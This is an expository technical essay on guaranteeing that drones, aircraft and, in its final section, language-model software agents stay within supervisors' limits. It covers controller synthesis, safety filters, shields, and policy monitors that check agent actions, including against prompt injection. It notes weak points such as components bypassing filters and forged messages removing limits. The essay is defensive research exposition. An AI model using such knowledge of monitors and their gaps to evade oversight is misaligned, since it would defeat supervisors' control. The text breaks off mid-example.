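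The guarantee holds for the physical drone only if the list of possible next states is complete. The designer also has to check the drone's path between steps, because a drone that is outside a no-go area at two consecutive steps may have cut across a corner of it in between.

This kind of caution reduces the number of states from which the controller can guarantee that the drone stays inside the limit. Suppose the model lets the drone's speed vary enough that, whenever it moves, it may end up one position further than planned. In the game with stop orders, this removes (4,2), because braking to speed 1 might carry the drone to position 6, and leaves 16 states. The loss is necessary if the drone's speed really varies this much. If the model includes the variation only because its cells are coarse, smaller cells would recover the state, but halving the cell size in three dimensions of position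 and three of speed multiplies the number of states by 64.

Sometimes no controller can keep the system inside the limit in the worst case. If a gust could push even a hovering drone forward by one position at every step, the algorithm would remove all 24 states, since this drone cannot fly backwards. The designer would then have to give the drone a way to resist the wind, assume that such gusts don't continue, or accept a weaker guarantee. For models that include probabilities, Yin and colleagues describe a guarantee that the system satisfies its specification with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. An operator who is told that the drone "will" stay out of an area should also be told which of these guarantees applies.

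Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem avoid the grid in *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications* by extending GR(1) to programs that operate on integers and real numbers. Instead of a finite list of states, they use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas containing arithmetic can be true.

### What recent tools can handle

The annual SYNTCOMP competition tests synthesis programs on a shared set of specifications. In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) ran their program of the same name and its main rivals on the 1,585 LTL specifications from the 2025 competition, with 30 minutes for each. SemML 2.0 decided whether the specification was realizable in 1,412 cases and produced a finished circuit in 1,375, more than any other tool. These totals understate the differences between the tools, because all of them solved the same 924 specifications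 in under ten seconds. Another 128 were not solved by any tool.

SemML 2.0 saves time by building only part of the game and checking whether that part is enough to determine the winner. A machine-learning model predicts which part to build next. A bad prediction slows the program down but cannot produce a wrong controller, because the program still has to solve the game on the part it has built.

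*Natural Synthesis* (2026) gives machine learning a much larger role. A reasoning model writes the whole circuit in a hardware description language, or writes a strategy for the environment if it judges the specification unrealizable. A model checker tests the result against the specification and returns a counterexample if the result fails. With GPT-5.5, the method solved 1,392 of 1,586 competition specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of counterexamples, compared with 1,297 for the winner of the 2025 competition. It also solved more than SemML 2.0, although the two experiments used different machines and time limits.

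These circuits are not correct by construction, because the model writes them and the checker examines them afterwards. A circuit that passes still has as strong a guarantee as a synthesized one for the same formula and assumptions. The method produces one working controller but not the winning region, so it doesn't show which other actions would have been safe. A designer needs that information to let another component choose the action.

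Either kind of guarantee depends on the software that produces it. The developers of SemML 2.0 wrote their own model checker to validate its results. *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Modal Logic* (van Hulst, Reniers and Fokkink, 2014) goes further, presenting a different synthesis method with a correctness proof checked in the proof assistant Coq. In its framework, controllable events can represent the actions of a machine's actuators, and uncontrollable events can represent sensor readings.

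The competition figures are a poor guide to performance for robots in large, detailed surroundings. In *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) note that a complete model of a machine and its surroundings often has too many states for the game to be solvable in practice. Their method, which handles safety specifications, first builds a controller from the formula alone and gives each output a condition on the machine's future behaviour. For the drone, "accelerate" might carry the condition that the aircraft can still stop before the boundary. A second program checks these conditions against a particular machine and keeps the outputs whose conditions hold. In their experiments, a prototype scaled better than the standard method when the model of the machine was large. The conditions can also be reused when the model changes, such as when a robot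 receives new mapping data, whereas the standard method has to start again.

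## Changing the limit while the system is running

Suppose the inspection drone is in the corridor from the previous section, at position 3 and speed 2, when a crew starts work ahead of it. The operator moves the last allowed position from 5 to 3. Even if the drone brakes as hard as it can, it will reach position 4, so the controller cannot keep it within the new limit.

Neither the proof for the old limit nor the proof for the new one covers a flight during which the limit changes. The first covers only flights that keep to the position 5 limit throughout, and the second covers only flights that begin in the new winning region. The old controller allows position 3 at speed 2, which was safe until the operator moved the limit.

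With the two-step stop order still in force, the old winning region has 17 states and the new one has 11. In five of the six lost states, the drone has already passed position 3. In the sixth, (3,2), it is still within the new limit but cannot stay there. A program that compared only positions would accept the new limit at (3,2) and then violate it, so the program should instead check whether the current state is in the new winning region.

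### When the new limit cannot hold at once

The system could refuse the change. The operator would learn immediately that the drone cannot respect the new limit and could move the crew instead, but the limit would not protect the crew in the meantime. A refusal is more useful if the system also reports the nearest boundary that the drone can respect, which is position 4 here.

It could also accept the change and delay it until the drone reaches the new winning region, but that only works if the drone will get there. In *Automatic Reconfiguration of Untimed Discrete-Event Systems*, Macktoobian and Wonham (2022) use supervisory control theory to ask whether a system, starting from the state in which a user commands a change, can be sure of reaching a state that permits it in finitely many steps. They answer this by working backwards from the states that permit the change. This drone can't be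 sure of reaching one, because it can't reverse. A drone flying laps would eventually reach one, but the crew would have to wait.

Another possibility is for everyone to agree beforehand on a permitted breach. For example, the drone may overshoot a new boundary by one position and must then stop. This limit is weaker, but the crew knows how much room to leave.

Finally, the drone can always keep enough margin to obey a whole class of future limits. At speed 1 it can stop where it is, so it can respect any boundary that isn't behind it. At speed 2 it needs one more position to stop, and at speed 3 it needs three. If the operator may draw a boundary at the drone's own position at any time, the top speed is 1, and a 60-position flight from rest to rest takes 61 steps instead of 32. If the operator promises to leave one clear position, speed 2 is safe for as long as the operator keeps the promise.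 The margin seems worth the longer flight for limits that protect people, but when a change only reassigns work, delaying it is usually the better choice.

### Specifying the changeover

Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues treat the changeover as a separate synthesis problem in *Assured and Correct Dynamic Update of Controllers* (2016), for which they implemented seven case studies. A longer version, *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers*, followed in 2020. Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel summarise the method and extend it to drones with recurring tasks in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021).

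The method adds four events to the model. The first, hotSwap, replaces the running controller with a new one. The new controller then chooses when to perform the other three: stopOld ends the old limit, startNew begins the new one, and reconfig switches to the new model of the machine and its surroundings, loading new software if necessary. If A is the condition that the old limit imposes on each state and B is the new one, the update has to satisfy

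1. A W stopOld, so the old limit holds until the controller ends it;
2. Θ, a transition requirement that the user writes;
3. G(startNew → G B), so the new limit holds from then on;
4. G(hotSwap → (F stopOld ∧ F reconfig ∧ F startNew)), so the change does eventually happen.

Θ usually requires that the old limit not end before the new one has begun. HotSwap is uncontrollable, like the stop order in the previous section, so the synthesis program must find a transition to the new limit that satisfies Θ from every state the old controller might be in when HotSwap occurs.

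Condition 4 has no deadline. In one of Zudaire and colleagues' examples, a delivery drone is carrying two packages to its next stop when a new rule forbids carrying three at once. The controller delays the new mission until it has dropped both packages at that stop and collected the next one. This delay is sensible for packages, but if the new rule is meant to protect a crew under the flight path, Θ needs a time limit. With that limit, the synthesis program may report that no valid update exists.

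The usual Θ can also be impossible to satisfy. In another example, a no-fly zone moves from one side of a patrol area to the other. Every location lies in either the old zone or the new one, so the drone cannot switch without violating one of the limits. Without Θ, the drone could do anything between stopOld and startNew. Zudaire and colleagues instead allow a gap between the limits but confine the drone to two cells at the bottom of the map until the new limit begins.

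A real quadcopter flew a version of this mission over 163 locations, each a ten-metre square. A laptop on the ground computed the update in 7.4 seconds while the drone was in the air. The drone stopped following the old limit while it was inside the new no-fly zone, and started following the new limit only after it had left. Computing updates for three other missions, with 48 to 1,834 locations, took 1.8 to 36.8 seconds. These four missions show that the method can work on real and simulated aircraft, but they don't show how often an operator's change would be impossible.

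The computing time also adds to the delay. At 10 metres per second, the inspection drone would fly 74 metres under the old limit in those 7.4 seconds.

### Unfinished tasks and forgotten prohibitions

A drone may still have unmet obligations from its old mission when the change arrives. Zudaire and colleagues drop the old mission's liveness requirements at the swap unless Θ preserves them. In *Live Synthesis*, Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger (2021) require the new controller to meet any obligations still pending. Under the old rule G(request → F visit), a request pending at the update must still be followed by a visit, but a later request need not be unless the new specification includes the rule too.

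An update can be correct after one known history, or it can be universal, meaning correct whenever it happens. Finding either kind has the same doubly exponential worst case as ordinary synthesis. In tests, 17 of 21 pairs of old and new specifications allowed a universal update, including all nine for robots. The slowest of these took about 17 seconds and the rest under three. One failure involved expanding an arbiter, a program that shares a resource among clients, from two clients to three. The update was possible from only 6 of the 11 combinations of unfinished duties. In the other five, an old request required the new arbiter to issue a grant that its own specification forbade as unrequested.

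The same conflict would arise if a technician asked for an inspection of tank 4 and the operator then banned the drone from that tank. If the drone is still required to inspect the tank, no controller can satisfy the combined specification. A supervisor's limit must therefore be able to cancel unfinished tasks.

Prohibitions have the opposite problem, because in both methods an old rule of the form "always stay out" lapses at the changeover unless the new specification repeats it. An operator who sent only a new no-go area would delete all the existing ones. The software that assembles the new specification should therefore keep existing prohibitions by default.

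### Preparing a controller for limits it has not met

Much of the calculation can happen before the system runs if the designer knows what kinds of limit to expect. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, do this for a shield, a small verified program that replaces another component's unsafe actions. Their simulated robot senses a square region around itself, which has 400 cells on the coarsest grid. Any of these cells may contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible limits. The program computes one least restrictive controller per cell in advance, rather than one per limit. When the robot detects which cells are blocked, the shield keeps only the actions that the controllers for those cells all permit. It then removes states that have no action left, and repeats this until every remaining state has one. Corsi and colleagues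 prove that the result is the least restrictive controller for the combined limit, at least when the program can do these calculations exactly.

The preparation took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. Adapting to each new view took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, which was up to five times faster than starting again. However, the robot's model has a time step of a tenth of a second, so an adaptation that takes one second finishes ten steps late.

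The robot must also stay safe while switching from one shield to the next. Corsi and colleagues make each shield treat everything beyond the visible square as forbidden, and keep it in use until the robot reaches a state that the next shield can handle. They prove that this is safe if all obstacles are stationary, since any newly seen wall was already there, outside the area where the old shield kept the robot. An operator's new boundary, however, can appear inside that area, where the robot may be moving fast. The proof does not carry over to such a change, and the drone at (3,2) is a counterexample. The simulated robot also got stuck at times, which is safe but may leave it in an inconvenient place.

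*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) covers tasks as well as prohibitions. Its method computes a template instead of a single strategy. The template has three kinds of rule: moves the controller must never make, moves it may make only finitely often, and groups of moves from which it must keep choosing if it keeps having the opportunity. To add an objective, the program adds that objective's rules to the template. If a broken actuator rules out one move in a group, the controller can use another without a new calculation. The rules for different objectives sometimes conflict, and then the program has to recompute. The method can miss solutions in principle, but the prototype found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games. It was also much faster than the leading existing solver when many objectives were added one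 at a time.

The universal safety controllers described in the previous section are designed to handle changes to the machine rather than to the limit. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that their method finds a correct controller for any machine on which the safety specification is realizable. The running time is doubly exponential in the specification but only linear in the size of the machine's model, so accommodating a new model takes much less computation than accommodating a new specification. In their robot tests, the walls of the maze belong to the model, and the simplest specification simply forbids collisions. A designer could probably represent no-go areas as walls too, so that moving one changes only the model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) is more restrictive, because its shields adapt as they learn about unknown quantities but its safety condition cannot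 change.

All these methods shorten the calculation. None of them helps a drone that is already outside the new winning region when the limit arrives.

### Stopping somewhere safe

An order to stop is the most drastic new limit, because it forbids everything except coming to rest. The system can obey only if it can reach a safe resting state, which engineers of automated cars call a minimal risk condition. A car might stop on the hard shoulder with its warning lights on. Hovering is a safe resting state for a drone only briefly, because the battery runs down.

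Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, describe a case where stopping creates the hazard. A delivery drone that loses its wireless connection must land where it is, and a ground robot may be underneath. The risk is higher in a city, where concrete buildings weaken the signal. One remedy they describe is to have the drone land only in prescribed zones on roofs.

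The designer can build this into the calculation by listing the acceptable resting states and requiring that one of them always be within reach. Suppose position 3 in the corridor is above a walkway, so the drone may cross it but not stop there. The original limit at position 5 and the two-step stop order apply. This removes only state (2,2), leaving 16 states, because from (2,2) the drone can be at rest in two steps only by stopping over the walkway.

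The resulting controller may surprise the operator, though. If the drone is already at rest at position 3 when the operator orders it to stop, it has to fly on to position 4 to obey. The specification should state whether "stop" means to cease moving or to reach a safe place, and the operator may well want a separate command for each.

### Late and lost commands

If the deadline runs from the moment the operator presses the button, delay on the radio link leaves less time for braking. A one-step delay turns the two-step deadline into a one-step deadline, which reduces the top speed from 2 to 1. Delay in both directions matters when the operator draws a new boundary, because the screen shows the drone's position late and the command also arrives late. With half a second of delay each way, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels 10 metres beyond the position on the screen before it starts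 to brake, and another 10 metres while braking. The nearest boundary it can stay within is therefore 20 metres ahead of the position on the screen, even if the operator draws the line instantly.

To guard against lost commands, the designer can make the drone's permission to continue expire unless the operator's console keeps renewing it. If b is the number of seconds since the last valid message from the console, then G(b ≥ 2 → F≤3 (speed = 0)) requires the drone to stop within five seconds of losing contact. The designer should also require it to stay at rest until contact returns. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, proposes similar monitoring inside the machine. The system keeps a description of how each part should behave, so if a sensor reports 10 times a second instead of the expected 20, the system can notify the operator or stop relying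 on that sensor.

Expiry can also strand a drone that loses the signal behind a steel tank, because the drone will stop where no message can reach it to restart it. The route planner could avoid such places. Alternatively, the drone could return to the last point where it had a signal, but it would be moving without supervision on the way.

A message changing the limit can be lost, so the drone should acknowledge the change. It can do so when the startNew event occurs, and the operator's map should show the new area as pending until the acknowledgement arrives. If the acknowledgement is lost, the crew stays out of an area that is already safe, which is better than entering one that is not yet safe.

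### Conflicting and forged commands

Commands can also arrive in the wrong order. If the operator lifts a ban and then reimposes it, but the messages arrive in reverse order, the drone will treat the ban as lifted. Numbering each operator's messages prevents this, provided the drone ignores any message older than the last one it accepted from that operator. Numbering doesn't resolve conflicts between two supervisors, which require the rules of precedence set in the specification before the flight.

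A second change may arrive before the first is complete. The update conditions above cover a single change, so the second is a new synthesis problem, and it may start when neither the old limit nor the first new one is in force. The two changes may also be impossible to satisfy together. Zudaire and colleagues' software has a preset fallback controller for events that the current controller cannot handle. If a fallback like this were used with a supervisor's limit, it would need its own proof that it reaches a safe resting state from wherever it takes over.

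The drone can detect forgeries by requiring each message to carry a cryptographic code that only someone with the operator's key can produce. The message numbers also prevent an attacker from replaying a recorded copy of a genuine "ban lifted" message. Neither measure prevents jamming, so a drone whose permission expires will stop whenever someone jams its link.

Because the controller is ready for a stop at any step, a forged stop order or a jammed signal can delay the drone but cannot push it outside its limits while the other assumptions hold. A forged message that loosens a limit can push it outside them, so a designer might demand much stronger proof of identity for a clearance than for a stop order. Replacing the controller itself, which Zudaire and colleagues' ground station does over Wi-Fi, should require the strongest proof, because anyone who can forge that message can remove every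 limit at once.

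## Enforcing limits around a component that has not been verified

The designers of the inspection drone may want a route planner that no synthesis program could produce, such as a neural network that chooses routes from camera images. Nobody can prove much about what such a network will do in a new situation. The designers can still guarantee that the drone stays out of the operator's no-go areas by putting a small verified program, a safety filter, between the network and the motors. The filter checks each command from the network, passes it on if it is safe, and replaces it if it isn't.

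Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) say that the filter must keep the machine inside its limits and, subject to that, should change the proposed command as little as possible. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes such filters around neural networks that steer spacecraft.

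### What needs proof

The guarantee has to hold for any command the network might propose, so it requires no proof about the network. Designers can retrain the network or replace it with a larger one without verifying the filter again.

The designers do have to prove that every command the filter passes or substitutes leaves the drone in a state from which it can still respect the limit. These proofs assume that the sensors report the drone's state accurately enough, that the drone moves as the model predicts, and that commands reach the motors only through the filter. The guarantee would not cover a network that could send commands to the motors directly or alter the filter's code.

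The filter guarantees only that the drone stays within the limit, so a drone with a bad planner may stay out of every no-go area but never inspect a tank. Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to add to the designers' confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

### The Simplex architecture

The simplest kind of filter has a backup controller and a switch. In this design, known as the Simplex architecture, the backup controller performs one well-understood manoeuvre, such as braking as hard as possible. The safe set consists of the states from which that manoeuvre keeps the drone within the limit forever. At each step, the filter does the following:

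1. It predicts the state that the network's command would lead to.
2. If that state is in the safe set, it passes the command on.
3. Otherwise, it uses the backup controller's command.

A drone that starts in the safe set never leaves it, because any command that passes the test leads to another safe state and, by the definition of the set, so does the backup command.

Suppose the drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a no-go area, so it needs 10 metres to stop, and its filter runs ten times a second. If the network keeps outputting the same speed, the filter passes the command until one more step would leave the drone less than 10 metres from the area. The filter then makes the drone brake at full strength.

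In straight flight, the drone's best option is to brake hard, so the safe set equals the winning region. If the drone could also turn away, a backup controller that only brakes would give a safe set smaller than the winning region, and the filter would intervene earlier than necessary.

The designers can calculate the safe set before the flight, but this becomes intractable for complicated machines. The filter can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre on board, starting from the predicted state. It passes the command if the simulated drone comes to rest without crossing a boundary. This suits an operator who changes the limits often, because the simulation takes the boundaries as input data. But prediction errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre, so the method works best when the drone can reach safety quickly.

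Even the backup planner can be unverified if a filter uses simulation to check its escape routes. The filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe checks each route the planner suggests and stores the last one that passed. If the planner later fails to find a new route, the drone follows the stored one to the end.

The filter also needs a rule for handing control back. An unlatched filter does so as soon as the network's command is safe again. If the network keeps directing the drone towards the boundary, the drone may alternate rapidly between accelerating and braking, which wears out the machinery. A latched filter keeps control until a further condition is met, such as a person's approval. A latched filter seems better for a limit that protects people, since an operator will probably want to know why the network directed the drone across the boundary before letting it fly the drone again.

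### Control barrier functions

A filter can also intervene gradually. The designers choose a function h of the drone's state that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it, and the filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number (a more general version replaces αh with an increasing function of h that is zero at zero). The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. A drone that starts with h above zero therefore never gets below it. If some command within the machine's power always satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

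For the drone, let d be its distance from the boundary in metres, v its speed towards the boundary, and u the commanded acceleration, which must be between −5 and 5. The stopping distance is v²/10, so a suitable function is the distance left over after stopping:

h = d − v²/10.

Its rate of change is −v − uv/5. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ 5h/v − 5.

Full braking, u = −5, satisfies this condition whenever h is at least zero, so the filter always has a permitted command. The simpler choice h = d would not work, because its rate of change is −v, which the current command does not affect.

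The filter then finds the permitted u that minimises (u − p)², where p is the network's proposal. Suppose the drone is 15 metres from the boundary at 10 metres per second and the network proposes an acceleration of 2. The stopping distance is 10 metres, so h = 5 and the condition is u ≤ −2.5. The filter therefore sends −2.5, the nearest permitted command. If the network had proposed −3, the filter would have sent that command unchanged. A tenth of a second later, the drone is 14.01 metres away at 9.75 metres per second, h has fallen to 4.51, and the filter requires slightly harder braking, with u ≤ −2.69.

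This filter stops the drone from accelerating once it is 20 metres from the boundary and then makes it brake progressively, whereas the Simplex filter does nothing until about 10 metres. A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 2, the drone could hold its speed until it was 15 metres away.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet. It mixes the pilot's command with one from a backup controller that makes a level 180-degree turn. The backup controller's share is e^(−βh), where β is a positive number, so it is close to zero far from the limit and reaches 100% when h is zero. This avoids both the derivatives and the optimisation, which would be slow for a model as complicated as an aircraft's.

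In September 2024 the aircraft flew 14 tests with limits on altitude, position and g-force, some of them in combination. Pilots tried to break the limits, and the filter passed every test. In the g-force test, though, the measured load went outside the permitted range of 0.2 to 4 g by fractions of a g. For that limit the software only capped the command, and its model of the aircraft predicted no overshoot.

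### Shields for learning systems

A shield is a filter that designers compute from the winning region of a safety game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program has to try actions to find out what they do, so it needs protection during training as well as afterwards.

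Alshiekh and colleagues keep an unverified learner within a limit by adding a shield, a component that restricts which actions the learner can take. They use the limit and a coarse model of the environment to compute the winning region, which is the set of states from which the shield can always keep the learner within the limit. The shield permits exactly those actions that stay inside this region. They prove that the learner never breaks the limit if the environment fits the model, and that no shield with this guarantee could be less restrictive.

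One example is a 100-litre water tank. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the learner from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and there may be no outflow.

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. If it acts after, it replaces unsafe choices with safe ones, which also works for a trained network that has no information about the shield. But if the learner receives the reward for the replacement action, training doesn't discourage it from proposing the unsafe one. The shield must then stay in place after training, even if removing it would save computing power, because the network may never have learned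 to avoid unsafe actions.

The 2017 experiments were small and included two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and an Atari submarine game. The reported shield computations took two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing into walls at the end of training.

Later work has tried to reduce the effort of modelling the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. This is convenient for experiments, but someone would have to check a model of a real yard because the guarantee depends on it.

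*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield that learns from data how the machine moves and allows for uncertainty in what it has learned. On a standard task, balancing a pole on a cart, the theory guaranteed safety with a probability of at least 0.98, and the measured probability was 1.000. Two methods that train the controller to respect limits without a shield scored 1.000 and 0.910. The task is too easy to show much about the value of shielding, but the score of 0.910 shows that training alone can fail even on an easy task.

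### What a monitor of a single run can enforce

In 2000 Fred Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches a single run as it happens and can do nothing but halt it.

A monitor that works by halting runs can enforce only safety properties, which are properties where every bad run has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The monitor has to decide from the finite part of the run it has seen, so it must halt a bad run at some definite point. No continuation from that point can be acceptable, since otherwise the monitor would also halt good runs.

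A monitor can therefore enforce "never enter the loading bay" but not "eventually inspect every tank". It also cannot enforce every safety property, because halting the planner does not stop a drone that has momentum. Simplex filters and shields can do more than Schneider's monitor because they supply their own actions. A filter could in principle enforce the inspection by flying the drone to the tanks itself, but it would then need a verified controller for the whole task, which the designers did not have.

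Limits on the probability of a violation raise a related difficulty, because they apply to all the runs a controller might produce. The operator of a drone in gusty wind may have to accept a small chance of a violation, since a shield that blocked every action with any risk might keep the drone on the ground. Many probabilistic shields therefore block an action only if it is much riskier than the safest one available at that moment. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that this rule does not bound the total risk. In one of its examples, the safest plan has a 10% chance of ending badly, but a controller that first takes two optional risks of 10% each raises the total to 27.1%.

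They also prove that no shield can always guarantee a bound on the probability of a violation while leaving every acceptable controller alone. Suppose the wind pushes the drone into the north lane or the south lane with equal probability, and each lane has a shortcut through a no-go area. The operator tolerates violations on at most half of flights (an unrealistically high limit, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). A controller that takes only the north shortcut is acceptable, and so is one that takes only the south shortcut, but one that takes both enters a no-go area on every flight.

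The shield observes only one lane per flight. If it permits the shortcut in both lanes, it fails to stop the third controller. If it blocks the shortcut in either lane, it interferes with one of the acceptable controllers. Classical shields avoid this problem because they permit no risk, so their decisions don't depend on what the controller would have done in the other lane.

In practice, Heck and colleagues build a shield from records of past behaviour. The shield first permits only the safest actions. Recorded choices are then added one at a time, and each is kept only if the worst controller the shield would permit still meets the bound. The resulting shield is always safe, but it depends on the order of the records and may need very many of them to become permissive.

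### Wrong sensing

Every filter uses an estimate of the machine's state to check safety. If a drone's position reading is off by three metres, the filter can let it fly into a no-go area while calculating that the drone still has a safe margin.

If designers know how large the component's error can be, they can allow for it. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to a driver who knows the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour and avoids speeding by staying 5 below the limit. Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues call such an error bound a perception contract. They first prove that the vehicle is safe as long as its perception error stays within the bound. They then estimate statistically how reliably the neural network stays within it, taking account of conditions such as fog and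 glare. The team has applied the method to lane tracking in cars and to landing systems for aircraft.

The combined guarantee is no stronger than the statistical estimate it relies on. An estimate made from summer images is poor evidence about a snow-covered yard, even though the proof about the controller remains correct.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that takes the perception network's errors into account when it computes the controller. It runs one or more quick checks on each of the network's outputs, such as whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8 or whether small changes to the input would alter the output. It then uses test data to measure how often the network is right for each combination of passed and failed checks. The synthesis program includes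 these error rates in its model, so the controller can act more cautiously when an output is less reliable.

In their example, a mobile robot must decide at each waypoint whether to continue or wait for another moving machine to pass. The controller must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing the journey without a collision, and the designers can choose between faster and safer versions that meet this requirement. This requirement suits a warehouse robot whose collisions are minor. A 10% chance of hitting a maintenance crew would be unacceptable, and a stricter requirement might be impossible to meet with the same network.

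### Inaccurate models and conflicting filters

The overshoot in the F-16 test came from a small difference between the aircraft and its model. Designers can allow for such differences by adding a bounded disturbance to the model, but this makes the safe set smaller.

The designers must decide separately what the filter does when conditions exceed the assumed bound, and a standard shield handles this case badly. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the system wins automatically if the environment does something the model rules out, since the guarantee was never meant to cover that case. The shield then permits every action. If the drone's model assumes wind below 12 metres per second and a stronger gust arrives, the shield would stop protecting the no-go areas just when the drone most needs it. The designers should instead treat the mismatch as an alarm and have the drone land or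 call the operator.

A filter can also cause a failure through its effects on other components, even when each component works as its designers intended. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a safety system that brakes hard if the car strays from its path and gets too close to an obstacle. A separate component limits how fast the car can change its steering angle at low speed, to protect the steering. When the car makes a sharp turn into traffic opposite a concrete barrier, it can't steer quickly enough and drifts towards the barrier. The safety system slows it down, which limits the steering even more, and the car can end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection.

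Two filters can conflict as well. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft about to both hit the ground and cross a boundary on the map. If each limit has its own filter and the more urgent one acts first, the aircraft may climb safely but cross the boundary. A single filter could search for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it takes more work to build and verify. If the designers choose separate filters, the supervisors' rules of precedence have to cover this case too.

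### Too much caution

Designers usually handle uncertainty by adding a larger safety margin, but a large enough margin makes the main controller useless. The recovery-based shield that did well on the pole-balancing task was also tested on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It kept the robot perfectly safe, but only by intervening at every step, so the learned controller never controlled it. The backup controller could stabilise the robot only from a small set of states, and the shield could not verify that any other state was safe.

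A cautious filter can also reduce safety indirectly, if people respond by switching it off. The designers of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took this danger seriously. Auto GCAS is a Simplex filter with the pilot as the main controller. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control once the aircraft is clear.

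The developers of an automatic recovery system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground ranked its requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", with its main purpose last. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The developers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot in a later study thought that a single false recovery would lead pilots to turn the system off.

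Air Combat Command reports that testing of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The system entered service in 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS pulled it out. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* and Hobbs and Li's *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) both report that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These figures leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they don't give its failure rate. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions.

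Auto GCAS enforces the Air Force's limit against the pilot's commands. The people who approved its requirements are the supervisors, and the pilot takes the neural network's place as the unverified component. But the pilot also has some of a supervisor's powers, because he or she can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off. This makes sense in a cockpit, since an alert pilot may have information that the terrain map lacks, and an unconscious pilot can't override the recovery.

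A drone's neural network should have none of these powers. The override should be on the operator's console, along with two other features that Auto GCAS gives its users: a notice whenever the filter takes or returns control, and a record of every intervention.

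## Enforcing limits on software agents built on language models

The company that flies the inspection drone might also use a software agent to turn each flight's data into a report. The agent is a program that repeatedly gets the next action from a language model, carries it out, and sends the result back to the model. Its actions are file operations, network requests and tool calls (requests for other software to do something, such as send an email). The site manager supervises the agent and wants it to publish reports but keep customers' contact details inside the company.

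Nobody can prove what the model will propose, so the proof has to cover a layer that permits or refuses each action, as a shield does for a drone. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and places a monitor outside it that checks every action against a set of rules, called a policy, before the action runs. The check works the same way whether the model has misinterpreted its task or is following hostile instructions hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection.

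Limits are easier to enforce on a software agent than on a drone in one respect. A drone has momentum, so its filter has to intervene well before the boundary, whereas a software agent's filter can block a forbidden action, such as sending a file, when the agent attempts it. Blocking an action is usually safe, though it can leave a job half done. But it is harder to tell what a software agent's action will do. A drone's limit concerns position and speed, which sensors measure, while the manager's limit concerns where information ends up, and one short command can start a program that opens thousands of files.

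The agent must also be unable to bypass the checks. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in an isolated environment, a program outside the agent's reach inspects outgoing requests. According to NVIDIA, this program also keeps the real passwords and access keys, and adds them to a request only after it has passed inspection.

### Asking a solver about a change in permissions

A long-running agent will often need access that nobody foresaw, and someone has to decide whether granting it would allow anything the supervisor forbids. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes how OpenShell's policy prover translates permissions into logical formulas and uses Z3, an SMT solver, to look for concrete values that make a formula true.

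Suppose a network request has a host h, a method m and a path p. The method GET reads a page and POST sends data. The manager's policy allows the agent to read anything on the company's report server but to post only drafts:

M = (h is the report server) ∧ (m = GET ∨ (m = POST ∧ p starts with /drafts/)).

The agent asks for permission to read and post anywhere on that server:

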